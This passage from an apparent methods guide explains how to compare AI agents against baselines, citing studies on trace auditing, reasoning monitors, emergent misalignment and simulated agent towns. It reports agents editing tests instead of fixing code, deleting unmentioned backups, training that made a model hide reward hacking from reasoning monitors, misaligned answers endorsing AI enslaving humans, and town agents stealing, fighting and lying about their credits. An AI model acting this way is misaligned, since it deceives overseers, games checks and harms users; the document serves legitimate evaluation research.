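- Implementation covers edits to code or other files.
- Validation covers running tests or building the program.
- Debugging covers edits that follow a failed test or build.
- Finalisation covers the last actions after a successful test, or the agent's exit.

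A run can return to implementation, validation or debugging several times. The rules favour a few long phases over many short ones, so a single stray action does not start a new phase.

They work less well for agents that begin by running a command instead of inspecting files. The software may find no phases, in which case it treats the whole run as implementation. This happened in 16 of the 49 tasks in the study.

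### Aligning two runs

Runs rarely have the same length, so the fifth event in one may correspond to the eighth in the other. The researchers align the phases with dynamic time warping, a method that pairs up two sequences in order but lets one item pair with several neighbouring items in the other. A pair costs 0 if both phases have the same type and 1 if they don't. The method finds the cheapest alignment by building up a table of costs:

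D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)]

Here d(i, j) is the penalty for pairing phase i of one run with phase j of the other, and D(i, j) is the lowest total penalty of any alignment that reaches that pair.

Take the two coding agents that have to make a failing test pass. In this invented example, the test concerns a program that reads dates, and each trace has four events:

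| Event | New agent (system) | Old agent (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads test_dates.py (orientation) | Reads test_dates.py (orientation) |
| 2 | Writes test_dates.py (implementation) | Reads dates.py (orientation) |
| 3 | Runs the tests, which pass (validation) | Writes dates.py (implementation) |
| 4 | Writes CHANGES.md (finalisation) | Runs the tests, which pass (validation) |

The new agent goes through four phases and the old one through three. The formula gives these total costs, with the new agent's phases in the rows and the old agent's in the columns:

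| | Orientation | Implementation | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Implementation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Validation | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Finalisation | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The path with the smallest total follows the diagonal of zeros and then moves one step down, for a total of 1. It pairs the old agent's orientation, implementation and validation phases with the same phases in the new agent. The new agent's finalisation phase has no counterpart, so the path pairs it with the old agent's validation phase too.

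Within each pair of phases, the software matches smaller stretches of the run by the reasons the agent gave. A stretch starts where the model writes some reasoning and ends at the next piece of reasoning or at the end of the phase. To compare two pieces of reasoning, the software gives each word a weight, which is higher if the word is frequent in that piece and rare in the others. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights, a and b:

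similarity = Σ aₖbₖ / (√Σ aₖ² × √Σ bₖ²)

The result is 0 if the two pieces share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. If it is below 0.5, the software leaves the two pieces unmatched.

Suppose the new agent writes "make the date test pass by updating its expected value" before its edit, and the old agent writes "make the date test pass by correcting its parser". The two sentences share seven words. If all words had equal weight, the similarity would be 7/√(10 × 9), or about 0.74, and the software would then compare the edits. It would record a "target mismatch", because one agent changed the test and the other changed the program. The other kinds of divergence are different content in the same file, a different outcome from a similar action, and an action that only one run took.

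The note that the agent with the skill wrote in CHANGES.md has no match in the baseline's trace, so alignment alone would miss it. An extra pass records every file that this agent wrote to and the baseline never touched.

The weak point is matching the reasons. If the old agent had written "the parser drops a leading zero", the two pieces would share only the word "the", and their similarity would be about 0.13. The software would then never compare the edits. The extra pass might not help, because the old agent had already read the test file, which presumably counts as touching it. The edit that testers care about most could therefore be missing from the results because the two agents worded their reasons differently.

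Testers who already have the label "edits a test file" can avoid this problem by searching each trace for such edits instead of aligning the traces. A McNemar test needs only a yes or no for each run. Alignment is more useful for finding where two runs diverged and for finding labels the testers had not thought of.

### What the audit found

The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 software tasks, once with a skill and once without. With a skill, the proportion of a task's tests that passed rose by only 0.3 percentage points on average, and it did not change on 45 of the tasks. Yet the traces contained 696 divergences, or about 14 per task, including 112 actions that only one run took.

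Hand-written rules then looked for five patterns among the divergences:

| Pattern | What the agent with the skill does | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-case prompting | Adds a check for a special case listed in the skill | 3.80 |
| Surface anchoring | Copies text from the skill that doesn't fit the project | 3.76 |
| Concept bleed | Adds material that the task did not ask for | 2.02 |
| Redundant exploration | Takes extra steps that lead to the same result | 0.86 |
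| Procedural scaffolding | Follows steps from the skill that the baseline leaves out | 0.22 |

The rules assigned 522 labels. Some divergences received several labels and others none, so this is not a count of separate events. About 80% of the labels came from the 37 tasks on which the baseline already passed at least 90% of the tests, where a higher pass rate was almost impossible. Comparing scores would have missed nearly all of this activity.

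Each condition was run only once, so nobody can tell how many of the 696 divergences the skills caused. One appendix example suggests that many could also have appeared between two runs without a skill. On a task in a database program, the two agents explored the code with almost entirely different searches and then made essentially equivalent edits.

The labels are uncertain too. The researchers based the five patterns on about 50 divergences they read in pilot runs, and they did not check the rules against labels assigned by people. On a task about writing safer shell scripts, the agent copied a template from the skill almost word for word, and its pass rate rose from 73% to 91%. The rules assigned ten "surface anchoring" labels to this run, although the researchers acknowledge that some of the copied text handled special cases correctly. The rule often seems to detect copying whether or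 not the copied text does any harm.

The rules also missed the clearest failure in the study. On a task about writing prompts, the pass rate fell from 100% without the skill to 80% with it. The software recorded nine divergences but labelled none of them. According to the researchers, the skill's procedure ended with a step to commit and document the work, and the agent stopped there, while the baseline went on checking its program. They tentatively call this "premature closure".

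Premature closure is easy to miss because it is an omission. The extra pass for one-sided actions covers only files written by the agent with the skill, so it misses checks that only the baseline ran. Testers can cover such cases by giving omissions their own labels, such as "finishes without testing the final version".

The totals are also unsuitable for the statistics of a paired comparison, because a single unusual run can produce a dozen divergences that aren't independent evidence. Testers should instead count each behaviour at most once per trace.

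### How general should a description be?

Whether a behaviour looks new depends heavily on how the trace describes it, as the two four-event traces show. TraceProbe aligns traces by finding their longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of matching events found in both traces in the same order, with or without other events in between. Two events match only if their types, targets and effects are compatible. If the traces include less or more detail, the same method gives a different answer. The first row below assumes that the agents used the same command to read the test file but different options to run the tests.

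| Level of description | The new agent's second event | Events in common | Does the event look new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact command | Replaces "5 Jan" with "05 Jan" in line 12 of test_dates.py | 1 | Yes |
| Type and file | Writes test_dates.py | 2 | Yes |
| Type and kind of file | Writes a test file | 2 | Yes |
| Type only | Writes a file | 3 | No |

If a trace records exact commands, almost every event is new, including harmless ones. In one pair printed in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, both agents used short Ruby commands to load configuration files, but one gave the full path and the other a path within the project. A text comparison would have treated the commands as different. A label as broad as "edits a file" would never lead to a flag, because every coding agent edits files.

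Very specific labels also make differences harder to detect statistically. "Writes test_dates.py" can occur only in the scenario that contains that file, so it could never produce the six discordant pairs that McNemar's test needs, however reckless the new agent was. Using exact commands as labels would also produce thousands of them, which would require a stricter correction for multiple tests. "Edits a test file" can occur in many scenarios and still distinguishes a suspicious edit from an ordinary one.

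A label can be general in this sense and still have an exact definition. TraceProbe's "search loop", for example, means at least ten searches or file reads in a row, with no write or test command between them. Shu and colleagues studied 2,500 runs from five combinations of model and agent program, and found search loops in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. With the same definition, search loops were also more common in failed runs on a second, harder set of tasks. Several other patterns were no longer associated with failure on the harder tasks, or became associated with success instead, so a threshold that suits one set of tasks may not suit another.

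Comparing runs in more detail can reveal more differences or fewer. Shu and colleagues compared failed runs with successful runs of the same task by a different agent. In the comparison of Codex with OpenCode, both using GPT-5.4, the agents chose different files in 95.0% of cases but different functions (named blocks of code within a file) in only 42.6%. In the comparison of Claude Code with OpenCode, both using Opus 4.6, they chose different files in 38.5% of cases and different functions in 52.4%. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers could identify the relevant functions in only some cases. Still, two agents may browse different files and end up at the same function, or open the same file and change different parts of it.

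An industrial study from before language-model agents shows how much a single type of event can matter. For *A Multi-level Methodology for Behavioral Comparison of Software-Intensive Systems*, Hendriks, van der Meer and Oortwijn (2022) worked with ASML, which makes machines that produce computer chips. Two engineers there had moved a software component from outdated to new technology and expected it to communicate with other components exactly as before.

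Hendriks and colleagues recorded the start and end of every function call between the component and its neighbours, on three sets of tests. Software turned these logs into state machines, which model the order in which calls can occur. Two models count as equal if they allow the same sequences of calls. The method presents the results at six levels of detail. The top level shows only whether whole versions differ, a middle level shows which functions differ, and the lowest shows the individual calls added or removed.

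On one of the three sets of tests, 6 of the component's 11 functions differed between the old and new versions. In the two functions that the researchers inspected at the lowest level, the difference was that the old version called a "log" function and the new version did not. The engineers confirmed that they had not yet connected the new component to the logging system. When the researchers removed all "log" calls from the old version's models and repeated the comparison, no differences remained.

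Removing the calls was sensible only because somebody had looked at them first. If the researchers had filtered out logging as noise from the start, they would have missed a real fault. Their traces did leave out the values passed to each function. In a second comparison, this hid the fact that two of the three sets of tests used different values from the third. Those two seemed superfluous because the third produced every sequence of calls that they did.

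For an agent, the equivalent mistake would be to record that it sent an email but not to whom. Testers can guard against this by keeping the raw logs and extracting more detailed traces if a result looks odd. They should still choose the level of detail for the main test before the first run.

### Comparing a trace with written rules

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) checks each run against explicit rules instead of comparing it with a second run. Its tool, AgentPex, converts each log into three parts: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool descriptions, and the messages in order. A language model extracts the rules stated explicitly in the prompt and tool descriptions, such as "do not give subjective recommendations". Separate language model calls then check the trace against these rules.

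Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 simulated customer-service conversations. AgentPex found at least one broken rule or skipped procedure in 48 of the 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had achieved a perfect score. The most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the prompt prohibited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this 449 times, GPT-4.1 29 times and o4-mini never. A trace that lists tool calls but not the messages they came in would not show this difference.

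AgentPex can find a violation that the system and the baseline commit equally often, which a paired comparison would miss. But AgentPex needs a rule to check. If no instruction mentions backups, an agent that deletes one has broken no rule, and only a comparison with another agent would show that the deletion is unusual.

After a paired comparison, testers could also use AgentPex's list of rules to check whether the prompt or a tool description calls for a flagged behaviour. In a small check, people confirmed that the prompt fully supported nine of ten extracted rules. The tenth was also in the prompt, but the extraction had dropped a condition. The list leaves out other explicit sources of behaviour, such as the surrounding code.

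TraceProbe can also use a language model to assign finer tags, such as "debug root cause", from a fixed list. Shu and colleagues keep these tags out of their main results because a different model or prompt might assign them differently.

### Does written reasoning belong in the trace?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning can distinguish runs whose actions look identical. If the office agent deletes a backup after writing "this is a copy of the archive", it may have misread the folder. The same deletion would be more worrying if the agent had written "the user will not notice".

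One argument for trusting such text is that models are mostly bad at controlling it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that gave more than 13 models instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a question about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were below 10%. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it, remarked on the mistake and then used it four more times. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist.

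But a model that can't follow such instructions may still learn during training to leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts to a high score, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

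In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the silence, although it comes from only two runs.

This result shows that a paired comparison can be seriously misleading. If testers use the model from the start of that training run as the baseline and the model from the end as the system, a search of the reasoning for talk of shortcuts will lead them to conclude that the new model cheats much less, even though its solutions show that it probably cheats more.

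Testers should therefore find out, if they can, whether either model's training put pressure on its reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's stated policy of avoiding training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Training can also push models to disclose more. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* proposes a method that trains models to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt has influenced them. A model trained this way might mention shortcuts more often than its baseline even if it took no more of them.

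Testers outside the company may not have the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, users of its models normally see final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and interactions with tools. A summary can omit the sentence a tester needs. If the baseline is an open model whose full reasoning is available, the two traces will also differ even where the models behave the same way.

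The safest approach is to keep the reasoning in a separate field and leave it out when labelling actions. Testers can then label the reasoning separately and read it for clues about why a flagged action occurred. For the office agent, "deletes a backup nobody mentioned" and "mentions the backup in its reasoning" would be two labels with separate counts. If only the second count changes, the new model writes about backups more or less often than the old one but deletes them about as often.

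## Which baseline should the system be compared with?

A company that finds its new coding agent editing test files could compare it with the old agent, with the same agent after removing one line from its prompt, or with a rival's model running in the same software. Each baseline differs from the new agent in a different way, so each comparison can reveal different behaviour and point to a different cause.

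### Removing one part

The closest baseline is often the same system without one part, such as a tool, a line of the prompt or an instruction document. Any difference between the two then shows what that part does while everything else is in place.

A result of "no difference" is harder to interpret. Suppose the prompt and a tool description both tell the coding agent to update old tests. If the testers delete only the line in the prompt, the agent keeps editing tests because of the tool description. If they delete only the tool description, the agent keeps editing tests because of the prompt. They could wrongly conclude that neither instruction affects the behaviour, and would discover the mistake only by removing both.

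Removing a part can also change more than the testers intended. A prompt without its section on testing is shorter and contains less about code, and either change might affect the agent. Testers can reduce this risk by replacing the section with neutral text of similar length and subject, as a medical trial uses a placebo.

### The model before a stage of training

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself isolates the effects of the training in between, intended or not. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, made this comparison to study an effect they had first reported in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no comment about it, then asked it eight questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the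 world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned.

The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the newly trained model gave them 20% of the time. These answers included advice to hire a hitman and claims that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

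The comparison shows that the training caused the change, but not which aspect of the training did. Any further training, or any training on code, might have weakened the model's good behaviour.

An earlier version may also be unable to take the same test. Betley and colleagues repeated their experiment on a model with no conversational training. After they trained it on code, it answered every question with more code, so they had to embed the questions in a small web program. The version of that model with conversational training gave more misaligned answers in this format than to plain questions. Testers who have to adapt a scenario for the baseline should therefore run the system on the adapted scenario too.

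### Controls that differ in one property

To find out which feature of the training mattered, Betley and colleagues trained further models as controls in nearly the same way. They reported that none showed similar misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the same datasets and published rates for two of the controls in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). In one of their experiments, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 57.7% of the time.

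| Baseline | Misaligned answers | Explanation that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0% | The questions draw such answers from any model |
| A model trained on secure code for the same requests | Near zero | Further training, or training on code, is enough |
| A model trained on the same insecure code, which users request for teaching | 0.2% | Insecure code is enough, whatever the reason for it |
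| A model trained to comply with harmful requests | No similar pattern | The model has merely lost its habit of refusing |

The teaching control is the most informative, because the model learns to produce the same code and only the users' requests differ. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intention behind the code matters. A model appears malicious if it secretly adds flaws to someone's program, but not if it supplies them to a teacher who requests them.

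Another of their experiments shows why the original model isn't enough as a baseline. They trained an open model from Alibaba five times on secure code and five times on insecure code, and regularly measured the probability it assigned to misaligned answers. For about the first 40 steps of training, the probabilities changed rapidly on both datasets. After that, they kept rising with insecure code and levelled off or fell with secure code. Without the secure-code models, the early change would have looked like an effect of the security flaws.

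They applied the same logic to lists of numbers. A model told to be evil wrote one set of lists, which often featured numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on this set, even though the training data didn't include the instruction. It showed almost no misalignment after training on lists that a model had written with no special instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful.

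In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used a placebo prompt as a baseline. They added a system prompt to every training example with insecure code, then tested the model without that prompt. Training produced much less misalignment when the prompt described a model whose code often contains a subtle error. The placebo had the same opening and closing sentences but replaced the description of the error with a statement that users often ask for code. It did not reduce misalignment, so the description of the flaw mattered, not just the presence of a prompt about coding.

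A control can still have the behaviour it is supposed to lack. Dubiński and colleagues wrapped the eight questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, which resembled the requests in the teaching data. The GPT-4.1 models trained on that data then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, while the secure-code models stayed near zero. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. The intention behind the code still seems to matter a great deal, but the teaching control showed no misalignment only when the questions were worded as in the first study.

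### When more than one thing differs

Dubiński and colleagues also found a second difference between the original model and the one trained on insecure code. Claude had written the code in the dataset, so GPT-4.1 was learning from another model's writing as well as from flawed programs. To separate the two, they had GPT-4.1 write its own insecure code for the same tasks and trained new models on that. These are the rates of misaligned answers with the classroom note:

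| | Claude wrote the code | GPT-4.1 wrote the code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 64.1% | 44.5% |
| Request for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

Both the request and the writer affected the rate. On plain questions, the rate for models trained without the teaching request fell from 57.7% to 28.7% when GPT-4.1 had written the code. A repeat that generated the code slightly differently gave 43.9%, 29.0%, 7.3% and 0.05% for the four cells of the table, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact rates. Even this design may be confounded, because the two models probably wrote different kinds of security flaw.

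The same approach works for the office agent if the company changed its model and prompt in the same week. Running all four combinations of old and new on 100 scenarios takes 400 runs instead of 200, but it shows how much each change contributes and whether the behaviour appears only when both are present.

### Another model in the same setting

Putting a different model into the same software isolates the effect of the model as a whole. It can't show whether a change in behaviour comes from the model's size, its data or some stage of its training, because models from different companies differ in all of these.

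*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared models in simulated towns of ten agents each. The agents could vote on laws, trade credits, write blogs, steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings, and they died if they ran out of energy. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four. All five towns had the same rules, roles and starting conditions, and each run lasted 15 days. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's own announcement, also titled *Emergence World*, and the rates come from the paper.

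| Town | Crimes | Crimes per 100 actions | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 4.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 0.04 to 4.2, depending on the model | 3 |

The paper's breakdown for the mixed town adds up to only 237 crimes. The gap could come from a different run or a different way of counting.

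Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" and published one representative run of each. They report that the exact numbers varied but the broad outcome for each town did not, and they make no statistical claims about which model is better. The number of repeats determines whether they support even the broad differences. Each run of a town counts as one test, because its ten agents affect one another and a single punch can start a feud.

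Suppose that each of two models had k towns, and that every town of one model had more crimes than every town of the other. If the model made no difference, the probability of such a clean split, in either direction, would be

p = 2 / C(2k, k)

With three towns of each kind, even a perfect split gives p = 0.10, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Four of each would give 0.029. But five kinds of town allow ten pairwise comparisons, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.005, and reaching that takes six of each (p = 0.002). This test ignores the size of the differences, though, and luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap between no crimes and 683 if it really recurred every time. The evidence that the choice of model affects what happens to a town is therefore reasonable. One published run of each is not enough to establish smaller differences, such as the one between Grok's 4.6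 and Gemini's 5.3 crimes per 100 actions.

The towns also differed in other ways besides the model. Each agent's prompt named the model that powered it, which might influence how the agent behaves. The researchers left each model on its vendor's default settings, including temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. Removing the name and matching the settings would have made the comparison stricter.

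### Ability and tendency

GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, partly because they did little of anything, so the low count alone doesn't show that the model is peaceful. They cast no votes, visited few buildings and failed to take the actions they needed to survive, and within seven days they were all dead. Gemini's town had more than 300 times as many crimes as GPT-5-mini's, but only about 13 times as many per action. Grok's town had far fewer crimes than Gemini's, but it lasted only about four days, and the two towns' rates per action were close.

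A system shows a behaviour only if it has both the ability and the tendency to do it. If the baseline lacks the ability, the behaviour will look like a new tendency when a more capable system shows it. In the office example, the new model deleted an unmentioned backup in 12 of 100 scenarios and the old one in 3. Suppose the old model found the backup folder in only 20 scenarios and the new one found it in 80. Each model then deleted a backup in 15% of the scenarios in which it could have, so the new model is more capable but no more reckless.

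Dividing by opportunities can also mislead, because the 20 folders that the old model found may have been the easy ones. A better test uses new scenarios that tell both agents where the folder is at the start. Testers can also ask the baseline directly to perform the behaviour. If it fails, the absence of that behaviour in earlier tests doesn't show restraint.

Emergent misalignment depends on a model's ability. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports almost none in GPT-4o-mini and very little in GPT-3.5 after the same training on insecure code. Its explanation is that a model has to infer a malicious intention behind the data and apply it elsewhere, which weak models may be unable to do. Somebody who compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o-mini after this training might conclude that GPT-4.1 has a worse disposition, when it may just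 be better at inferring the intention.

### Behaviour on both sides

A comparison can't flag what the system and the baseline do equally often. Agents in Emergence World sometimes told their neighbours that they had no credits left and would soon die, although the town's ledger showed that they had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed such false pleas in every town except GPT-5-mini's. A yes-or-no label for whether a town's agents did this would not distinguish Claude's town from Gemini's or Grok's. Models from different companies can also use the same loophole, as several did on the coding benchmark Commit0.

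A comparison also can't reveal the effect of anything written into both systems. All the agents' prompts listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, and added that physical violence is criminal. Comparing the towns therefore can't show how much this passage contributed to the fights. To measure that, the researchers would have to run Grok's town again without the passage.

### A program that follows rules, or does nothing

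A hand-written program can't share behaviour that models pick up in training. For the office agent, the company could write a script that deletes only the files named in the user's request. Any other deletion by the agent would count as a difference, so the comparison would come close to testing whether anyone asked for the deletion.

But such a script differs from the agent in almost every other way. It can't write a tactful email, so comparing everything the two do would mostly flag ordinary abilities. It also reflects how its author interprets the instructions. If a user asks the agent to "make room for a video", the author has to decide whether the script may delete an old backup. A script is therefore most useful for comparing a few actions with clear rules, such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders.

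The simplest rule is to do nothing. Research on side effects, the unwanted changes that an agent makes while carrying out a task, has examined this baseline closely. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that receive a reward for the task minus a penalty for changing their surroundings:

total reward = r − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

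Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers compared different choices of baseline in small grid worlds.

An obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent only has to walk to a goal. But once the person has eaten the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, and the agent is penalised for a change it didn't cause. With two of the three measures of change that the researchers tried, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it.

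Krakovna and colleagues then used the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent receives no penalty for it. In the experiments, the agent left the food alone.

Testers face the same choice when they check an office agent's effects on a shared drive. If they compare the drive after a run with the drive before it, they will blame the agent for a file that a colleague deleted during the run, or for a scheduled clean-up. They should compare it with a copy of the drive where the same colleague worked and the same clean-up ran, but the agent was switched off.

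Inaction also has drawbacks as a baseline. In another grid world, a vase breaks if it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty treats an intact vase as a deviation. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. A test doesn't create this incentive because it doesn't train the agent, but a comparison with inaction will still list every useful result as a difference. Someone then has to separate the changes the user wanted, such as an uploaded video, from those nobody wanted, such as a deleted backup.

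Krakovna and colleagues avoided the problem with the vase by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only, starting from the state the agent had already reached. To catch delayed effects, the method must also let both versions of events continue without the agent, because a vase that the agent puts on the belt is still whole one step later. Likewise, testers should leave the drive running for a while after the office agent finishes, in case it has scheduled a deletion for midnight.

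Doing nothing can also be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where inaction at any moment leads to a crash. When the baseline is a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no damage, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

### Running the parts separately

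If testers suspect that a behaviour arises from interaction, they can run the parts of the system on their own, as in Kubík's subtraction. For Emergence World, they would put each agent in a town by itself. But an agent alone has nobody to punch or rob, so the comparison would flag all social behaviour, surprising or not.

It is more useful to compare agents that live with copies of themselves to agents that live with other models in the mixed town, because this isolates the effect of the agents around them. Grok's agents committed 4.6 crimes per 100 actions in their own town and 0.4 in the mixed one. Claude's agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on the agents around it.

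The drop for Grok is large, but its roles changed along with the models around it. Grok powered all ten roles in its own town, including a "conflict mediator" whose prompt recommends physical confrontations and who was in the first fight. In the mixed town it powered only a scientist, an engineer and an intelligence specialist. Roles may not explain much of the drop, since Gemini played the mediator in the mixed town and committed only three crimes. Still, a fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns.

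The evidence about Claude is much thinner. All three of its crimes came from one agent, Kade, during a quarrel with an agent that had twice burned down Kade's home. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in Claude's own town. If Kade's crime rate were the same in both towns and its actions were independent, it would have had about a 26% chance of committing no crimes in Claude's town. The other nine agents there also committed no crimes, which makes the contrast somewhat stronger, but the three crimes are in effect one event because they came from a single quarrel. The quarrel shows that an agent running on Claude can retaliate when provoked, but it doesn't establish that living in a mixed town generally makes Claude's agents behave worse.

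### Choosing in advance, and using several baselines

A tester with enough baselines to choose from can get almost any behaviour flagged, and a critic of GPT-5-mini, Gemini or Claude could find a comparison that makes that model look bad. On crime, GPT-5-mini looks restrained beside Gemini and unruly beside Claude, which committed none. The order of the models changes for false claims of poverty, with 18 confirmed cases in Claude's town and 3 in Gemini's.

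Testers who correct for multiple tests have to count baselines as well as behaviours. If they try five baselines and report only the one with the lowest p-value, the chance of a false alarm for a single behaviour rises from 5% to about 23%, assuming the tests are independent. The increase is probably somewhat smaller in practice, because all five comparisons use the same runs of the system. Testers should fix the baselines in advance, like the labels, and report the results for all of them.

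Several baselines chosen in advance can make a finding much more convincing, because each can rule out a different explanation. If the testers claim an effect only when the system differs from every baseline, they don't need a stricter threshold for each comparison. Testing each at 5% keeps the chance of a false claim at or below 5%. However, requiring every comparison to succeed makes them more likely to miss a real effect. If each of three independent comparisons has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that all three do is only about 51%. Using the same runs of the system in all three comparisons usually raises that chance.

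Some types of baseline take much more work than others. For the office agent, the testers can reuse the system's 100 runs, so each extra baseline needs only 100 new ones. Controls that need training take far more work. To compare insecure code, secure code and code for teaching, Dubiński and colleagues used 40 trained models, 18 based on GPT-4.1 and 22 on GPT-4o. They asked each model eight questions 100 times in each of three formats, producing 96,000 answers to score.

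They needed several copies of each control because training also involves chance. In another of their experiments, nine models differed only in the random seed used for training. Under one prompt, some never identified themselves as Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A company that trained only one control could have ended up with a model at either extreme. Simulated towns also take a lot of computation to repeat. The published runs of the five towns contain 70,489 actions, so six runs of each would produce about 420,000.

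A sensible compromise is to screen all behaviours against one close baseline and use the other baselines only for behaviours flagged by that comparison. Suppose the company compares its new model with the old one, and "deletes a backup nobody mentioned" is flagged. The testers could tell the old model where the backups are, to check whether it had merely failed to find them. They could also run the new model with the previous prompt, and leave one copy of the drive alone to see which files disappear without any agent.

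## How much do two runs of the same system differ?

In 12 of the first 100 scenarios, the new office model deleted a backup that nobody had mentioned. If the testers ran it again on the same scenarios, it might do so 9 or 15 times, and in partly different scenarios. Testers can run the same system twice on each scenario, as a same-system pair, to measure how much the results differ when the system hasn't changed.

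### Where the variation comes from

Much of the randomness is deliberate. A program called the sampler draws each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. If an agent's next word is "delete" with probability 0.3 and "move" with probability 0.7, two runs differ at that point 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). At a temperature of 0, the sampler always takes the most probable token, which ought to make every run identical.

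In practice it doesn't, because the probabilities themselves vary slightly. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. A computer that keeps only four digits works out (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1000, but (0.4 + 0.4) + 1000 as 1001. The chips that run language models add long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a different result when the same request is in a different batch. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the sampler.

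Thinking Machines Lab published code in 2025 that gives the same result at any batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B produced 1,000 identical outputs with this code, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. Another team later reduced the throughput loss to about 34%. *CoRun* (2026) describes a different method with 15% to 324% more throughput than this approach. *Vosti* (2026) points out that repeatable arithmetic can't help if the scheduler or the cache supplies different inputs. Early in 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) found that people used deterministic serving mainly for debugging and verification. Testers who run an open model on their own machines can set up deterministic serving, but customers of a hosted model usually have no control over it.

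Tools and surroundings also add variation. A web search may return new results, or a colleague may rename a file during the run. *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, removes much of this by using a simulated clock, fixed seeds and a temperature of 0. Even so, repeated runs sometimes differed, and 8 of its 33 tasks accounted for most of the variation. In one of these, a download link expired quickly, and five of the tested models got inconsistent results. Since variation differs so much between tasks, testers should measure it on the scenarios they use for the comparison.

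Small differences can then grow, because an agent reads its own earlier output before each new step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, in which the agent had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded. One pair can't establish that the wording caused the failure, but it shows that one run can fail and another succeed after a trivial difference.

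### How far apart the runs end up

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models, each in two agent programs, on the 500 programming tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They repeated this ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. For each combination of model, agent program and temperature, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 28.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 32.4% in its best. A developer who ran an old and a new version once each could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

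Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation of the scores in any case, and increased it in some. It also lowered one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Testers who choose temperature 0 hoping for less variation may therefore study an agent that behaves quite differently from the one people use.

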